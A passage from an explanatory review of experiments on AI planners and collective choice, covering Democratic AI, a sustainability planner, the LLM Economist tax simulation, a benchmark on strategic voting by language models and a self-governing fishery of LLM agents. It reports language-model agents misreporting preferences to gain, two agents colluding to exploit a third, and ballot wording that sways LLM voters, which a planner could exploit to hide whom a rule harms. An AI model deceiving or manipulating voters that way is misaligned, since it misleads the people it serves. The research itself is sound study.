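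A planner trained to win votes also has an incentive to influence the voters, but this one could do so only through payouts. Participants could not manipulate its training because the researchers had fixed its rules before the test began. Participants learned the rules only by playing under them, and Koster and colleagues note that people might have voted differently if they had read a description of the rules or known which referee was a machine.

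### A planner trained for total return

Two years later, an overlapping team trained a planner for a different game (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*). The game has a shared pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, the planner offers units from the pool to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool, which can never hold more than 200. If the pool runs out, the game ends. The planner's reward was the total amount that players kept over the whole game, rather than their votes.

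In the first experiment, with 640 people, simple rules failed in different ways. When every player was offered an equal share, people kept too much and the pool usually collapsed. When offers were proportional to what players had returned in the previous round, anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. Under proportional offers, 60% of groups still had a pool after 40 rounds, but none still had all four players.

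The learned planner also withheld offers from players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was full. Players' total return was about 150% higher than under the proportional rules and more equally distributed. The pool lasted to the end in 65% of games, and in just over half of those all four players were still taking part.

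The team then wrote a formula that approximated what the planner had learned. It mixes equal and proportional offers, with a weight on equal offers of

(units in the pool / 200)²².

Equal offers get a weight of only about 10% when the pool has 180 units, but all the weight when it has 200. In a second experiment, the formula produced about as much total return as the planner and distributed it more equally.

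In a third experiment, the researchers retrained the planner on the additional data. It now produced a higher total return than the formula, though still with more inequality. But players preferred the formula. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. A vote might therefore have replaced the planner with rules that did worse on the planner's objective. The formula may have been popular partly because it was easier to explain, since the researchers had told participants in the second experiment how it worked.

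A final experiment suggests that the timing of a vote would also matter. When groups played three games in a row, total return rose from game to game under the retrained planner but fell under proportional rules. A vote after the first game would have come before most of the planner's advantage appeared.

### Language models that elect a tax planner

People in Democratic AI voted once, after the planner had stopped learning. In the LLM Economist, simulated workers vote every tax year while the search for better taxes continues. Karten and colleagues give each worker a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who resents high taxes or a teacher who supports them. Before each election, the candidates publish their reasoning and a proposed tax schedule. The candidate chosen by the majority becomes the planner and receives the record of earlier results.

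The candidates can think about coalitions. In one example, a candidate proposes lower rates on middle incomes and slightly higher rates on incomes above $1 million, reasoning that founders will support the plan and teachers won't object. The workers therefore vote on concrete taxes and on a planner that may favour its own interests, rather than on a welfare function.

In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as planner. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Karten and colleagues call this a tyranny of the masses. The lasting alliance is more surprising than the exploitation, because the excluded worker could in principle have offered one of the other two a better deal, as can happen when three selfish people divide a fixed sum. The published results do not show whether the third worker tried this.

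With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Each new planner reset the taxes, so welfare rose sharply when a good schedule won and drifted when a poor one did. Karten and colleagues suggest that elections can beat a fixed optimal tax when workers have different preferences, because turnover leads to more exploration. But replacing the planner at random would also increase exploration, so a comparison with random replacement would show whether the votes themselves helped.

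Frequent elections also give workers little time to judge each planner's results. In the test of tax-year length described earlier, workers took up to about 120 steps to adapt to new taxes, so even a 128-step year would leave them only a few steps between adapting and the next election. With 8-step years, they would judge each planner almost entirely by the disruption after its arrival.

These results are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. Karten and colleagues illustrate each of the two voting settings with a single run, and all their voters and planners used the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In a test without voting, replacing it with GPT-4o raised the planner's score from 90.0% to 98.2% of the maximum. A stronger model might also vote differently. The paper is also not entirely clear about who runs for office. It describes the challenger as generated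 by the language model, but in the three-worker run the workers elect each other.

### Whether language models vote strategically

The LLM Economist doesn't show whether its workers voted honestly. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that directly tests whether language models vote honestly. In each election, a model receives its true ranking of three to five candidates, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule. A program then tries every ballot the model could cast to find whether a lie would help and which lie would help most. A lie would help in exactly half of the 600 elections.

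The benchmark also varies the instructions. One version tells the model to vote according to its true preferences, and another tells it to get the best winner it can. A third reminds it that honest voting matters, and a fourth tells it to act as an expert in social choice. Comparing the results could show whether a model votes honestly because it fails to see a lie that would help it or because it was asked not to lie.

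Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the design but no results from language models. They report how often a completely random ballot would improve the result when a beneficial lie exists.

| Voting rule | Random ballots that improve the result |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

These figures mostly reflect how many different ballots have the same effect. Under plurality, only the first choice counts. If only one first choice leads to the best possible result, a random ballot has a 1/3 chance of picking it with three candidates, 1/4 with four and 1/5 with five. The average of these chances is 26.1%, which matches the benchmark's rate for random ballots under plurality.

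The table is therefore weak evidence about which rules are hardest to manipulate deliberately. Holliday and colleagues' neural networks manipulated Borda more easily than instant runoff, the reverse of the order in the table. The benchmark also includes the same number of manipulable elections for each rule, so it doesn't measure how often opportunities to lie arise.

Some evidence suggests that language models do misreport their preferences when they have enough information. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested them on methods for assigning people to places, such as students to schools. One was the Boston mechanism, which fills places with people who ranked them first before considering anyone else, so applicants can gain by ranking a safer option first. Agents that knew everyone's preferences gained by lying under this mechanism. They also lied under a more complicated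 method called EADA, but often ended up with a worse place.

Language models could also vote on behalf of people who don't have time. *Generative AI Voting* (2024) describes a simulation of 306 real elections, with more than 50,000 voter profiles, designed to find biases in how language models represent people. The journal version, *Generative AI voting* (2026), concludes that fair collective choice is resilient to such biases. This doesn't show whether a model would lie to get its user a better result, because a model told to win might predict a person's honest ballot perfectly and still cast a different one.

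### Agents that write their own laws

In some experiments, the participants write the rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five language-model agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. After fishing, they could propose laws written as short computer programs. A program tested each valid proposal and usually showed voters the proposal's immediate effects. If a majority approved the law, it took effect and stayed in force in later rounds.

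Each agent needed seven units of fish per round. The remaining fish doubled each round, up to a limit that differed between three fisheries:

- With a limit of 100, the fishery could supply 50 units a round indefinitely, more than the 35 that five agents needed.
- With a limit that fell to 65, the sustainable catch eventually dropped to 32.5, so agents had to save during the good rounds.
- With a limit that fell to 56, the sustainable catch dropped to 28, enough for only four agents.

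Rehm tested eight models, with five runs per model in each setting. In the abundant fishery, the group reached the end without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs when agents could make laws, compared with 21 when they could not. This difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the poorest fishery, the group succeeded in one run with law-making and in none without it.

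The agents proposed laws that could have saved the group but seldom passed them. Laws that removed a named agent made up about 17% of all proposals, and voters approved only 1.6% of them, compared with 35% of proposed limits on catches. Agents rarely voted for removal laws even when they were not the ones who would be removed.

Most runs in the poorest fishery still failed when one agent could pass laws without a vote; six of 40 succeeded. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the number of successes to 11, mostly because agents could share the reserve instead of removing anyone. Letting the models reason for longer also raised it to 11, but each of those successes involved removing at least one agent.

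### How the ballot described a law

In a controlled test, Rehm then took one law from an earlier run and changed what voters saw. The law removed an agent either immediately or later, when a certain condition was met. Only some ballots named the agent.

| What the ballot showed | Approval |
|---|---|
| Immediate removal of a named agent | 8% |
| Immediate removal of one unnamed agent | 15% |
| Later removal of a named agent | 33% |
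| Later removal, with nobody named | 55% |

The second row comes from a follow-up test, in which the other figures were similar. When the removal came later and nobody was named, two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had noticed it. Yet in the poorest fishery, voters approved this version about as often as a similar law that removed nobody.

A planner that drafts the ballot could exploit this by proposing a rule that will later harm one group, without saying which. A vote on objectives has a similar weakness even if nobody intends it. Voters can't tell from "Maximise the sum" that each member of B will end up with a utility of 1, unless the designer also publishes the payoffs. Rehm's voters were language models, though, so people might react less strongly to the wording.

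The agents' preferences also changed with their instructions. In the poorest fishery, they approved their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. If a language model votes for a person, a single sentence written by its designer could therefore change its vote, and it would be hard to tell from the vote alone whether it reflected the person's wishes or the designer's wording.

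Rehm's experiment had only five agents per group and one type of resource, and the controlled test used a single law. The experiment also had no separate planner, so agents never had to predict how a learning system would turn their vote into rules.

### Repeated votes on objectives

The experiments with votes cover different parts of the loop.

| Experiment | Voters | What they voted on | Repeated votes | Planner still learning |
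|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic AI | People | Two sets of rules | No | No |
| LLM Economist | Language models | Tax planners | Every tax year | Yes |
| Self-governed fishery | Language models | Laws they had written | Up to once a round | No planner |

None of these experiments has tested people who vote repeatedly on a learning planner's objective and can gain by misreporting their preferences. Some pilot participants in Democratic AI voted twice, but Koster and colleagues used those games as training data and did not report how the votes changed. Their main experiments also gave participants only two options, which removed the most familiar reasons to misreport.

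Participants who vote repeatedly on three objectives while the planner is still learning could try any of the manipulations described earlier, from false rankings to free-riding. An experiment with one vote and a fixed planner cannot show how common each manipulation would be, or whether one kind would make another less useful.

Puppe and Rollmann could identify dishonest ballots because they had assigned each voter an ideal result. In a game with a planner, participants' rankings of the objectives depend on what the planner would do with each one. Researchers could first run the planner under every objective, record the payoffs, and show them to half of the groups before the vote. Uninformed voters who departed from the ranking that the payoffs implied might simply have guessed wrong. Informed voters who did so would be more likely to be voting strategically, though some might also care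 about other people's payoffs.

The researchers could also vary how often people vote. Some groups might choose an objective once and keep it, while others vote every few rounds. If the groups that vote repeatedly did worse, the cause could be strategic voting, the time the planner needs to adapt, or both. Adding groups in which the objective changes on a fixed schedule, without a vote, would help separate the two. With 40 groups of eleven, the experiment would need 440 people, less than a tenth of the 4,776 who took part in the first three Democratic AI experiments.
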